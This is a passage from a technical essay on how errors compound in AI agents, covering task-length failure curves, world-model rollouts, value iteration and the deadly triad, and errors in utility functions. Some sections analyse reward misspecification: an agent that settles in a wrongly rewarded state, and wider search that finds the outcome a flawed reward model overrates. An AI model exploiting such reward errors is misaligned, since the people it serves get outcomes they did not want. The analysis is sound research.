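The choice of curve matters most to users who need high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a constant failure rate implies 99% success on tasks of up to 35 minutes, compared with two minutes if k = 0.6. Ord regards such figures as deeply uncertain because a third curve fits the data about as well and gives different figures.

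Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success curves cannot show whether an agent becomes safer once it has survived the first part of a task. Suppose an agent fails at a rate of 10% per hour on half of all tasks and 50% per hour on the other half. Its average success rate drops by 30% over the first hour of task length, but only by 12% between five and six hours, because by then nearly all the successes come from the easier half. The failure rate seems to fall although it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao also shows that the same curves are compatible with a failure rate that rises during each task.

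Repeated runs of the same task give more information about how the failure rate changes during a task. Suppose that the flexible curve holds within each task and that tasks differ only in a fixed multiplier on the failure rate, independent of their length. Zhao proves that the chance of r runs all succeeding at length t then equals the chance of one run succeeding at length r^(1/k)·t. If the failure rate were constant, four runs would all succeed half the time on tasks a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. In METR's data, according to fits that Zhao cites, the length at which four runs all succeed half the time is only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon. That corresponds to a k of about 1.6, so the failure rate would rise during a task, contrary to the earlier reading.

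This conclusion assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which may not hold. Zhao tested this assumption on a small scale with two open models, using a task in which every step could be checked. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered the models' accuracy on the same first steps. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. Accuracy also fell when the steps did not depend on one another, so earlier mistakes cannot be the whole explanation. In the bound εH², ε is fixed, but for these models it increased with task length.

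### Errors that come in clusters

The constant-rate model also treats failures as independent, which does not fit METR's data well. When METR ran an agent several times on the same task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. Zhao reports that this figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent. On tasks near the 50% horizon of GPT-5, a 2025 model, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore often reflects which tasks the agent was given, and retrying a failed task helps less than it would if runs were independent.

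Errors also cluster within a run. Rahman and colleagues found wrong steps far more often after a wrong step than after a correct one. There are at least three possible explanations: the first mistake may have put the files in a bad state, the agent may be continuing faulty reasoning from its own notes, or that part of the task may simply be hard. To separate the second explanation from the other two, an experimenter can insert a mistake into the agent's history, leave the files and the remaining task unchanged, and see whether the next step gets worse. The remedy depends on the cause, because cleaning up the history would help against faulty notes but would not restore a deleted file or make a hard part of the task easier.

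### Systematic and erratic failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's research fellowship, asked whether models fail in the same way each time or in a different way on every attempt. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that all attempts share, and variance measures how much the attempts differ. Incoherence here is variance divided by total error. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose answers scatter around the right one.

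Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, all current in summer 2025, on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were no more coherent and sometimes less. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

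Variance can make up a larger share of the error without growing, because its share also rises when bias falls faster. In a further experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimisation procedure step by step, and the larger ones reduced their bias much faster than their variance. Incoherence rose sharply when a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on the same problem, but this does not prove that long reasoning causes erratic errors, since an attempt that has already gone wrong may also take longer. The method also needs a known right answer, so it is of little use for studying hidden or open-ended goals.

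The finding is hard to reconcile with the one-line model. If a is positive and every step adds the same bias and an independent random error, bias's share of the error can only rise with the number of steps, because random errors partly cancel. Hägele and colleagues found that it fell. Their result would fit better with forks, where an early chance choice sends each attempt down a different path, much as a tiny rounding difference can change which word a language model picks. This is only an interpretation, since they did not trace where the attempts diverged.

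It is also compatible with METR's data, in which most sets of repeated runs ended the same way, because METR records only success or failure. An agent that fails a task six times in six different ways counts as perfectly consistent in METR's data, but its errors could be highly incoherent by Hägele and colleagues' measure. Whether an agent's errors vary or repeat affects what a developer can do, because combining several attempts reduces variance but does not reduce a shared bias. Hägele and colleagues add that combining attempts may be impractical for agents whose actions cannot be undone.

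## Errors in the world model

The learners that Simchowitz and colleagues studied went wrong because they did not know how their environment would respond to their actions. An agent with a world model can roughly predict those responses, so it can compare actions before taking any. How far ahead it can usefully predict depends on how small errors grow or shrink over many steps.

### Predicting from predictions

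Suppose a car's world model predicts where the car will be half a second after a given turn of the wheel. To look ten seconds ahead, it makes twenty predictions. The first starts from the position the sensors measure, and each later one starts from the previous prediction. Researchers call this chain of predictions a rollout.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, used two numbers to derive a limit on the error of a rollout. The first, Δ, is the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct starting point. The second, the Lipschitz constant K, is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. For example, if a step can increase any distance by at most 10%, so that positions 1 cm apart end up as much as 1.1 cm apart, K is 1.1.

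Let e(n) be the distance between the predicted and the true state after n steps. The model starts step n from a state that is already wrong by e(n−1), and the step stretches this error to at most K·e(n−1). Even from the true state, the model could have missed by Δ. Together this gives

e(n) ≤ K·e(n−1) + Δ

If the rollout starts from the true state, the limit is Δ after one step, Δ(1 + K) after two, and in general

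e(n) ≤ Δ·(1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

This is the one-line model with K as the amplification factor and Δ as the fresh error, but it gives only an upper limit on the error. As before, the limit levels off if K is below 1 and grows exponentially if K is above 1. With Δ = 0.01, the limit after 50 steps is 0.099 for K = 0.9, 0.50 for K = 1 and 11.6 for K = 1.1. Asadi and colleagues show that the error can reach the limit if the model is linear and deterministic. The actual error is usually smaller, because errors partly cancel and few steps amplify a difference by the full factor K.

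K can be the constant of the model or of the real environment, whichever is smaller. Developers still cannot prevent compounding just by training a model with a K below 1, because such a model is inaccurate wherever the environment stretches differences between states. If two states 1 unit apart end up 1.1 apart in the environment, and the model predicts that they end up at most 0.9 apart, its prediction for at least one of them must be off by at least 0.1. With K = 0.9 and Δ = 0.1, the limit levels off at 1 instead of 0.1.

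Error growth that comes from the environment is a matter of conditioning, so a better model cannot remove it. *Certified World Models* (2026) demonstrates this on the Lorenz system, a standard three-equation example of chaos in which small differences double about every 0.77 units of time. Making the error a thousand times smaller therefore extends a useful forecast by only about 7.6 units. In rollouts of a neural network trained to predict single steps, differences grew at a rate within 1–8% of the true one.

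### From wrong forecasts to lost value

An error in a forecast matters only if it changes how well the agent does. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, connects the two. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for utilities between 0 and 1. Suppose the model misstates the utility of a situation by at most r, and the probability of any set of next states by at most ε. The value it predicts for a policy is then wrong by at most

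r/(1 − γ) + γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

The square comes from two factors of 1/(1 − γ). At every step, the forecast may depart from reality with probability ε, which can make the predicted utility wrong at all later steps, by up to γ/(1 − γ) in total. Adding up these possible errors over all steps, with discounting, contributes the second factor.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the second term is 9.9, out of a maximum value of 100. With γ = 0.9, it is 0.09. An agent that chooses its policy using such a model, or any other estimate of value, can lose twice the estimate's error.

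For larger errors the lemma becomes too pessimistic. At ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.99 it allows an error of 198, although no policy is worth more than 100. Lobel and Parr trace this to the usual proof, which adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step even when none is left to misplace. They instead follow the probability that forecast and reality still share, which is at least (1 − ε)^t after t steps. The resulting bound is 66 in this example and never exceeds 100. Some pairs of model and environment reach it exactly. (With r = 0, twice this bound is the one that Tětek and colleagues give for an agent with wrong beliefs.)

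The lemma's bound does not depend on K, so it stays finite even in a chaotic environment. Once a forecast departs from reality, the lemma counts all later utility as wrong, however far off the predicted state is. Because utility is capped at each step and discounted over time, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ).

A finite bound may still be useless, however. If a model predicts one exact position for the car and misses by a millimetre, it has given the true position a probability of zero. Then ε is 1, and the bound allows nearly all the value to be lost. Asadi and colleagues therefore measure how far the predicted probability would have to move to match the true one. If utility changes by at most L per unit of distance, the predicted value is wrong by at most

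γ·L·Δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK))

This requires γK to be below 1. With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and Δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.9 for K = 0.9 and 9.9 for K = 1. Discounting outweighs the growth of errors when K is below about 1.01. Above that, the formula gives no bound, and only the cap on utility limits the loss.

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) extended this result to agents that also learn their utility from data. The bound held in all 525 simulated cases, but the median ratio of the bound to the actual error was about 65. A bound this loose can reassure a developer when it is small, but a large value is little help in predicting how well the agent will do.

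### How long learned models stay accurate

In most recent measurements, errors grow with the length of the rollout, but at very different rates. Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, measured how much small learned models stretched the distance between pairs of states over 20 steps. For 95% of the pairs, the distance grew by less than a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 for a simulated pendulum and about 3 for balancing a pole on a cart, or 3–6% per step. At 5% per step, the limit after 20 steps is only 1.7 times the limit for K = 1, a difference that a 20-step test could easily miss, but after 100 steps it is 26 times as high.

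Bhand and Joshi also trained the models to keep their longer rollouts consistent with what happened. In videos of drifting digits, this lowered the stretch from about 5 to 1 and halved the prediction error. The training did not bring the stretch below 1 in the tasks where an agent acts, and on the pendulum, they found no sign that less stretching improves planning.

Slow error growth can be a bad sign, because it can occur when a model's forecasts lose the differences between cases. *LeHami* (2026) compared rollouts with the true motion and found that unconstrained models' rollouts from different starting points drifted together, so the forecasts lost information about where they had begun. *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in forecasts for intensive-care patients. Over eight steps, the best model's error rose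 by about a fifth, from 8.52 to 10.28. Another model's error also grew slowly, but only because its forecasts had collapsed toward the average patient. Developers should therefore check whether forecasts for different cases remain as different as the cases themselves.

One-step accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy over many steps. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), one model had low short-term error, but its errors grew exponentially in longer rollouts, while those of three other models grew much less. *PAN* (2025) reports that two systems with the same video generator behaved in opposite ways over long rollouts.

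Language models can also serve as world models by predicting what a program or website will return. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on recorded interactions and let agents complete tasks with the model's predictions replacing the environment's responses. They then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment and divided the success rate by the rate the agents achieved when working there directly. This ratio was between 0.91 and 0.96 in three text games with fixed rules, but only 0.67 in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model had to invent search results. Giving the model the real search results at the start raised the ratio for one agent from 0.56 to nearly 1.

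Errors can also build up within a single prediction. Most language models write a predicted state from left to right, so a wrong detail near the start can cause errors in the rest. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) compared these models with masked diffusion models, which can fill in the parts of a state in any order. In simulations of software tools and similar environments, the diffusion models' predictions were more coherent and better grounded in the facts given than those of left-to-right models more than four times their size.

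Long rollouts can still be useful if the agent stops them in time. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained agents on rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. They trained several models on the same data and ended a rollout when the models' predictions differed too much. They also rescaled the values inside each network, which helped limit compounding errors. Versions with short rollouts did worse because they relied more on an inflated estimate of the rewards after the rollout.

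### Starting again from what happened

In model predictive control, an agent plans a few steps ahead, takes the first action, observes the result and plans again. Each new rollout starts from the observed state, so prediction errors from earlier rollouts do not carry over, and the error bound depends on the number of steps in the planning window rather than the length of the task. With K = 1.1 and Δ = 0.01, a single forecast of 50 steps can be off by as much as 11.6, but a forecast of five steps can be off by at most 0.061, however many steps the agent has already taken.

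In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) measured the benefit of replanning with a published world model. In a maze, agents reached the goal in 77.1% of runs when they followed a single plan and in 91.0% when they replanned after every action. Replanning also raised success from 73.6% to 87.5% in a task with a wall in the way, but barely changed it in a task that required pushing a block into place (67.4% to 68.1%). With a much smaller search for each plan, however, replanning raised success on the block task from 12.5% to 36.1%. New observations can therefore make up for a poor plan as well as a poor forecast.

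Replanning cannot correct an agent's estimate of a quantity it never observes. Suppose a robot has no battery gauge and assumes that each step uses 0.9% of a full charge, when it uses 1%. After 80 steps, the robot's estimate is 28% and the true charge is 20%. Every new plan starts from the old estimate, so the battery error grows as it would in a single 80-step rollout. Li and colleagues mention the contents of a closed drawer as another hidden quantity. An agent can open the drawer, but it first has to consider that its guess may be wrong.

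Replanning also comes too late after an irreversible action. In WebShop, the task ends at checkout, so the agent cannot return a wrong purchase. Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout first and continue shopping if the world model predicted failure. With at most two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, but most other agents gained only a few percentage points. Allowing up to 50 checks reduced GPT-4-turbo's rate to 25.6%. According to Li and colleagues, repeated checks changed what the agents did next and led them into situations where the world model was less reliable.

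Even a reversible action can have effects beyond the planning window. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a reliable short forecast does not show that a decision with later consequences is safe. In the example of the scanned letters, deleting the old file names might look harmless over the next five steps but cause trouble later, when someone needs them to correct the dates. A longer window would reveal the harm, but it would also give prediction errors more steps to grow. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adds that hidden quantities and abrupt events, such as collisions, make long rollouts especially fragile. A tiny difference in position can determine whether a robot's gripper catches a cup or knocks it over, so K can be very large for that one step.

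### When a perfect model still fails

A long-range plan can fail for reasons other than wrong predictions. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) studied simulated robot-arm tasks using latent models, which predict a compressed numerical description of the camera image instead of every pixel. A planner predicted five steps ahead for each candidate sequence of actions and ranked the sequences by how close they came to the goal. This ranking was reliable only for goals five to ten steps away, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend the range.

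Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts every outcome exactly. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when they moved the target from five to twenty steps away. The learned model reached 40% at that distance, so its prediction errors explained almost none of the failure. The planner scored actions by how close they brought the robot to the goal within five steps, but a robot may first have to move away from an object to grip it properly.

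Replanning helped little when the goal lay beyond the rollout. With five-step rollouts, it raised success from 23% to 30%. With thirty-step rollouts, which could reach many of the goals, it raised success from 36% to 52%. Adding intermediate targets, taken every five steps from an expert's run, raised success with five-step rollouts to 76%. Such a run is usually unavailable. In *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) train a planner to find reachable targets itself.

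Other studies also found that better predictions may not help. In *IMWM* (2026), giving a planner exact predictions barely improved its success, and on one task the planner did worse with them than with the learned model. The remaining failures occurred because the search did not find good action sequences, although the paper limits this conclusion to the amount of search and the scoring rule it tested. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a planner that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away, and likewise concludes that prediction errors did not cause the drop.

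*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of that planner's model, whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. The planner did better on nearby goals with the more accurate versions. On distant goals, it did worse than random actions with the two most accurate ones. The versions also differed in how much of the past they used, so the comparison does not prove that accuracy itself made planning worse. But a developer who chose the version with the smallest one-step error would have picked the worst one for distant goals.

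## Errors in planning and in estimates of value

A planner can fail even when its predictions are exact, so planning needs its own error analysis. Stability theory applies more directly to planning than to any other part of an agent, because many planning methods are repeated calculations. In these methods, the agent starts with rough estimates of how good each situation is and improves them round by round, sometimes before it has acted.

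### The Bellman update

Suppose an agent has an estimate V of the value of every situation. The Bellman update looks one step ahead to calculate a better estimate. It gives every available action a score,

score = utility + γ × expected V(next situation)

and the highest score becomes the new V.

Let γ be 0.9. One action brings a utility of 0.5 and leads to a situation that the agent values at 4, so its score is 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1. Another brings no immediate utility but leads to a situation that the agent values at 5, so its score is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The new estimate is the higher score, 4.5. If the second situation is really worth only 4, the second action's score should be 3.6 and the new estimate should be 4.1, so an error of 1 in the situation's value has produced an error of 0.4 in the new estimate.

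Each update shrinks the largest error in V to at most γ times its previous size. V is multiplied by γ before it enters the scores, so an error of δ in V changes each score, and therefore the highest score, by at most γδ. The update is therefore a contraction with an amplification factor of γ if we measure the error by its largest value over all situations. As Bertsekas (2011) explains in *Approximate policy iteration*, repeating the update, a method called value iteration, leads to the correct values from any starting point. With γ = 0.9, value iteration reduces an error of 10 to below 0.01 within 66 updates.

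### What a small error in each update costs

An agent that faces very many situations cannot carry out the update exactly. It may have to fit a formula to a sample of them, for instance, and the fit will be slightly off. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the largest error e after k updates follows

e(k+1) ≤ γ·e(k) + ε

This is the one-line model with a = γ and d = ε, so the error settles at no more than ε/(1 − γ).

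The agent then acts on these estimates by taking the action with the highest score at each step. Let η be the error of the estimates and L the most the agent can lose. A good action can look worse than it is by up to γη, and a bad one better by up to γη, so a single choice costs at most 2γη. From the next step on, the agent follows the same flawed policy and can lose up to L again, discounted by γ:

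L ≤ 2γη + γL, and therefore L ≤ 2γη/(1 − γ)

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits this result to Singh and Yee (1994) and notes that with γ = 0.99 it multiplies the error of the estimates by 198. Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, combines the two steps. With η = ε/(1 − γ), the loss is at most

2γε/(1 − γ)²

For ε = 0.01, the limits are:

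| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible value | 10 | 100 |
| Error of the estimates | 0.1 | 1 |
| Loss of the policy | 1.8 | 198 |

With γ = 0.99, the estimates are still accurate to 1% of the scale, but the limit on the loss is useless because it is above 100, the most any agent can lose. To keep the loss below 1, each update would have to be accurate to 0.00005. Developers also rarely know how large ε is, as the lecture notes *Approximate dynamic programming* (2023) point out.

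The loss can reach this limit. Scherrer and Lesner (2012) show this in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* with a row of numbered states. In state 1 nothing happens. In every other state, the agent can move down one state without penalty or stay and receive a penalty, so it should always move. After many updates with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the estimate for one distant state can be 0.1 too high and the estimate for the state below it 0.1 too low. The penalty for staying in the higher state is about 0.18. Moving then scores 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09, and staying scores −0.18 + 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.09. The scores are equal, so the agent may stay forever and receive a total discounted penalty of 1.8.

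The next update shifts this flaw one state up the row, so each round produces a policy that fails in a different state. Scherrer and Lesner therefore let the agent cycle through the policies from earlier rounds, newest first. The newest policy may make the agent stay once, but the one before it makes the agent move on, so the agent pays the fee only once. They proved that cycling through all earlier policies lowers the general limit to 2γε/(1 − γ) in the long run. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit falls from 198 to 1.98, or to about 21 if the agent cycles through only the last ten policies. Older policies can thus protect against an error in the newest one, although none of them has a better guarantee on its own.

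Even when its error is bounded, an agent may not settle on one policy. Policy iteration, a related method, alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and choosing a better one. With approximate estimates, it can oscillate between poor policies. Bertsekas suspects this oscillation may explain disappointing results in Tetris. He also warns that more accurate estimates may not produce a better policy, much as some planners did worse with more accurate world models.

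The bounds also require every update to be accurate in every situation, whereas learning methods usually minimise an average error. With a million situations, the root-mean-square error can be as low as 0.001 even if the error in one situation is 1. Munos derived bounds from average errors, but they contain an extra factor that measures how much the situations the agent may reach can differ from those in the training data. For a deterministic walk along a chain, one version of this factor equals the number of states, so the bound is no better than the old one. Another version can stay small however long the chain is.

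### How learned values can diverge

The guarantee assumes that the error of each update stays within a fixed limit, ε. If the error grows with the estimates, the guarantee fails. This can happen when an agent replaces a table of values with a formula, because changing the estimate for one situation then changes the estimates for others.

Suppose the formula has a single parameter w and assigns the value w to state A and 2w to state B. The agent moves from A to B, and no utility ever follows, so the correct w is 0. After each move from A to B, the agent compares its estimate for A with γ·2w, the value that B suggests, and closes a fraction α of the gap:

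new w = w + α(2γw − w) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)]·w

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098. Raising the estimate for A to close the gap also raises the estimate for B by twice as much, so the gap widens. An error of 0.01 grows to about 115 after 100 updates. The factor is above 1 whenever γ exceeds 0.5, and a smaller α only slows the growth.

This requires a combination of three things, which researchers call the deadly triad. The first is approximation, here the shared parameter. The second is bootstrapping, which means learning an estimate from other estimates. The third is off-policy data, in which situations occur at different rates than under the policy the agent is evaluating.

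In this example, the error stops growing if any one of the three is missing. With separate table entries for A and B, the agent can change A without changing B. Without bootstrapping, it waits for the utility it actually receives, which is zero, and w shrinks by a tenth per update. To see the effect of the data, suppose that B leads back to itself and γ = 0.99. Each update from A then raises w by 0.98αw and each update from B lowers it by 0.04αw, so the error shrinks if the agent learns from B at least 25 times as often as from A. An agent that learns from its own long runs meets this condition, because in each run it passes through A once and then stays in B. In data from another source, A and B may be equally common, and the error then grows.

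*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) analyses the same transitions and calls the correct answer a repelling equilibrium, because the update changes nothing at exactly w = 0 but any deviation grows. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that this kind of learning converges for all linear formulas when the agent learns from its own policy's data. It attributes the divergence to bootstrapping methods, which typically do not minimise any fixed objective.

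The Bellman update is still a contraction, and the error grows because of the fit. If the agent updates both states exactly, each gets the value 1.98w, which reduces the largest error from 2w to 1.98w. The agent then chooses the w that best fits these two results. Because the formula must give B twice the value of A, the least-squares fit is 1.188w for A and 2.376w for B. The largest error has therefore grown from 2w to 2.376w, or by 19%. Bertsekas describes this as a major complication for iterative methods, because a contraction followed by a fit need not be a contraction.

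This cannot happen if the formula only averages the updated values, because an average's error is never larger than the largest error among the values averaged. Bertsekas finds that methods of this kind, which group states together, have better error bounds and behave more regularly, but can represent fewer patterns of values.

Baird's counterexample, from 1995, shows that value estimates can diverge even when the formula for them can represent the correct values exactly. It has seven states and eight parameters, enough to represent any set of values, and the correct values are all zero. The policy under evaluation always moves to the seventh state, but the data cover all seven equally. All the estimates share one parameter, which counts double in the seventh state. With γ = 0.99, the parameters grow without limit for any positive α, even if the agent knows exactly how the environment works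 and updates all states at once. More data of the same kind or a better world model would therefore not help. The estimates do converge if the agent updates each state as often as the policy under evaluation visits it.

Practical systems often combine all three ingredients without diverging. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), deep Q-learning uses a neural network, bootstraps and learns from stored experience that may not match its current policy. One such system, DQN, learned to play many Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) cites this success as a reason to study when the combination does harm. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023), neural networks converged even on Baird's example.

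That paper predicts divergence by comparing how much an update changes the estimate it is supposed to correct with how much it changes the estimate for the next situation, multiplied by γ. If the second amount is larger, the error can grow. For A and B, the second amount minus the first is 2γ − 1, the term in the formula for w. With many situations, the comparison uses an eigenvalue of a matrix. If the agent's preferred actions closely resemble those in the data, an update changes both estimates by nearly the same amount, so multiplying by γ makes the difference negative and the error shrinks. In the paper's experiments, keeping the policy close to the data was enough to prevent divergence.

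### The best of many noisy estimates

Choosing the highest estimate introduces a bias even if every estimate is right on average. Suppose ten actions are equally good and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error of typical size σ. The highest estimate probably owes its place to a large positive error, and on average it is 1.5σ too high. In general, if the agent picks the best of N estimates, the average overestimate is at most

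σ·√(2 ln N)

This limit is 3.7σ for a thousand options and 5.3σ for a million, so the overestimate grows only slowly as the search widens. He et al. use the limit in their analysis of planning and call the effect the optimizer's curse, a term from decision analysis.

An overestimate reduces the value the agent gets only if it leads the agent to choose a worse action over a better one, which is unlikely when their true values differ by much more than σ. If all ten actions are equally good, the agent gets less than it expected but could not have done better.

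Bootstrapping, however, lets the bias accumulate, because each Bellman update takes the highest score and carries its overestimate into the next round. Suppose every situation offers ten equally good actions, each score has a fresh random error of typical size 0.01, and γ is 0.99. Each round then adds a bias of about 0.015, and the estimates end up about 1.5 too high, which is 150 times the typical error of one score. Random errors would partly cancel in a plain sum, but the errors in the highest scores tend to be positive, so they add up.

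### Imagined and executed outcomes

Whether such a bias persists depends on where the agent gets its training data. He and colleagues studied this with RS-JEPA, a multi-level planner for robot arms. The lowest level searches a world model for actions a few steps ahead. Each higher level chooses intermediate targets for the level below, using a self-model that predicts where that level will end up if it pursues a given target. If a cup stands in front of a drawer, the self-model should predict that an arm reaching for the drawer will get stuck at the cup.

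The self-model first learns from recorded demonstrations, in which the arm always reached its target, so it predicts success everywhere. This makes the higher levels useless, because intermediate targets seem unnecessary if the level below is predicted to reach the final goal directly. He and colleagues prove that, with such a self-model, the planner behaves exactly like its lowest level alone.

The planner then practises, and the self-model learns from the results. If it learns from executed outcomes (where the arm actually ended up), its predictions for all K higher levels become correct within K rounds, whatever they were at the start. The lowest level never changes, so the self-model learns where it ends up in one round. The level above then has correct data to learn from in the next round, and so on up to the top. The correct self-model is the only fixed point, and the errors reach zero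 within K rounds, whereas a contraction may only shrink them by a constant factor each round.

If the self-model instead supplies its own training data, the data match its predictions from the start, and its optimism never goes away. Selection can increase this optimism, because the planner tends to pick targets whose outcomes the model overrates, and part of that overestimate enters the next round's data. In the one-line model, a is 1 and the fresh error is never negative, so the bias cannot fall. If the agent executes its choices, the same tendency helps, because the planner tries the targets the model overrates and collects data that correct the overestimates.

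The proof assumes a deterministic environment, a perfect world model and exact search. It also assumes that in every round, the planner tries every target from every starting point, and the self-model learns each outcome without changing its other predictions. This last condition rules out the shared parameters that made w diverge.

The simulated experiments did not meet these conditions, but executed outcomes still worked better. After five rounds of about 2,000 practice runs each, the success rate on ten long tasks had risen from 11.5% to 50.7% with executed outcomes, but only to 31.3% with imagined ones. The theorem would not lead us to expect any improvement from imagined outcomes, but in the experiment these came from the separate world model, not from the self-model itself. He and colleagues also measured the longest distance at which the planner reached at least half of its goals.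 With executed outcomes, this distance rose from 27 to 179 steps, apart from a dip in the fourth round. With imagined outcomes, it rose at first and then fell to 73 steps, a decline that a test after the early rounds would have missed. They attribute the decline to the accumulating bias.

On a real robot arm, the planner succeeded in 26 of 120 trials before practice and in 64 after it, compared with 43 for the best rival planner. The gains came mostly from tasks that required a detour or several stages. The arm opened the blocked drawer in 12 of 20 trials instead of 3, but it stacked cups in 14 instead of 13. He and colleagues then halved the size of the arm's movements and let every planner practise again. RS-JEPA inserted a peg in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 3 for the rival that took its targets from stored experience. The robot experiment had no version trained on imagined outcomes,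 so only the simulations compare the two kinds of data directly.

Outcomes of executed actions also take more work to collect. The simulated planner needed about 10,000 practice runs for each set of tasks, and on the real robot an operator had to reset the scene between runs. An agent cannot undo deleting the only copy of a file, so it cannot safely learn by trial which irreversible actions it overrates.

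## Errors in values

An agent can compare the results of its actions with its forecasts, but this does not show whether its goals were right. In the wedding example, a trip on the cheapest fare can go exactly as predicted and still make the traveller late. To isolate errors in values, suppose that an agent predicts and plans perfectly but has the wrong utility function.

### Nearly right everywhere

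Such an agent, like a backward stable computation, finds the exact answer to a slightly different problem. If its utility function is off by at most ε in every situation, its discounted loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) at every step, by Tětek and colleagues' bound. A small error in values therefore seems fairly harmless.

One reason for caution is that the factor 1/(1 − γ) grows without limit as the agent looks further ahead. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward M for reaching its final goal but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Suppose its reward function also mistakenly gives M/20 per step for an intermediate state that it only needs to pass through. Staying there forever earns more per step than the long-run average from pursuing the final goal, so an agent that maximizes its average reward stays there, even though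 the mistake is only 5% of the largest reward.

The bound also requires the utility function to be nearly right in every situation. A utility function is in effect a long list of numbers, one for each outcome. *What is Numerical Stability?* notes that the size of an error in such a list depends on the norm, the rule for combining many errors into one number. Two common choices are the largest error and the average error, and the same agent's average error can be small while its largest error is large.

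### One wrong value in a million

Suppose an agent chooses among a million outcomes. It rates all of them correctly except one, which it rates 1 although it is worth 0. The best outcome is worth 0.9. The average error is one millionth, and a developer who checked a thousand outcomes at random would miss the mistake 99.9% of the time. But the agent picks the bad outcome and gets 0 instead of 0.9.

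As in Tětek and colleagues' lemma about estimates, the loss is at most the agent's error about the outcome it picks plus its error about the best one. With N outcomes, this gives two limits:

loss ≤ 2 × largest error

loss ≤ N × average error

The problem is well conditioned if we measure the error by its largest value, but that value is 1 here, which is too large for the agent's values to count as nearly right. If we use the average error instead, the problem is extremely ill conditioned, because the loss is 900,000 times the average error.

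Better planning makes matters worse. Suppose the true values of the other outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the agent examines only some outcomes, drawn at random, before taking the one it rates highest:

| Outcomes examined | Chance of picking the bad outcome | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.090 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.900 |

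Searching more widely helps the agent find better options, up to about a thousand outcomes. Beyond that, it mainly makes the agent more likely to find an outcome that it rates too highly because of an error in its values.

Large errors can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every output. If our agent rated every outcome 0.5 too high, its average error would be 500,000 times larger than before, but it would still rank all the outcomes correctly and lose nothing.

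Developers usually measure something close to an average error, because they test a reward model on typical answers. A reward model is a network that learns from human judgments to estimate how good an answer is. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how such an error turns into loss when a language model writes many candidate answers and a reward model helps to choose one. The result depends on coverage, C, which measures how much more often a target policy gives its preferred answers than the original model does. If the target always gives one answer, and the original model gives that answer with probability p, then C = 1/p. For any method of choosing, there are cases in which the loss compared with the target is at least

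¼ · √(C × mean squared error)

The best methods keep the loss below a constant times the square root of C times the mean squared error, so √C acts as a condition number. In our example, the original model might produce each of the million outcomes equally often. If the target always picks the best outcome, C is 10⁶ and the mean squared error is 10⁻⁶, so the square root is 1 and the guarantee is not useful. If the target picks at random among the thousand best outcomes, C is only 1,000 and the square root is about 0.03. On average, those thousand outcomes are worth within 0.001 of the best one, so the agent can get a much better guarantee by choosing a target with a slightly lower value.

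### Omitted goods and extreme errors

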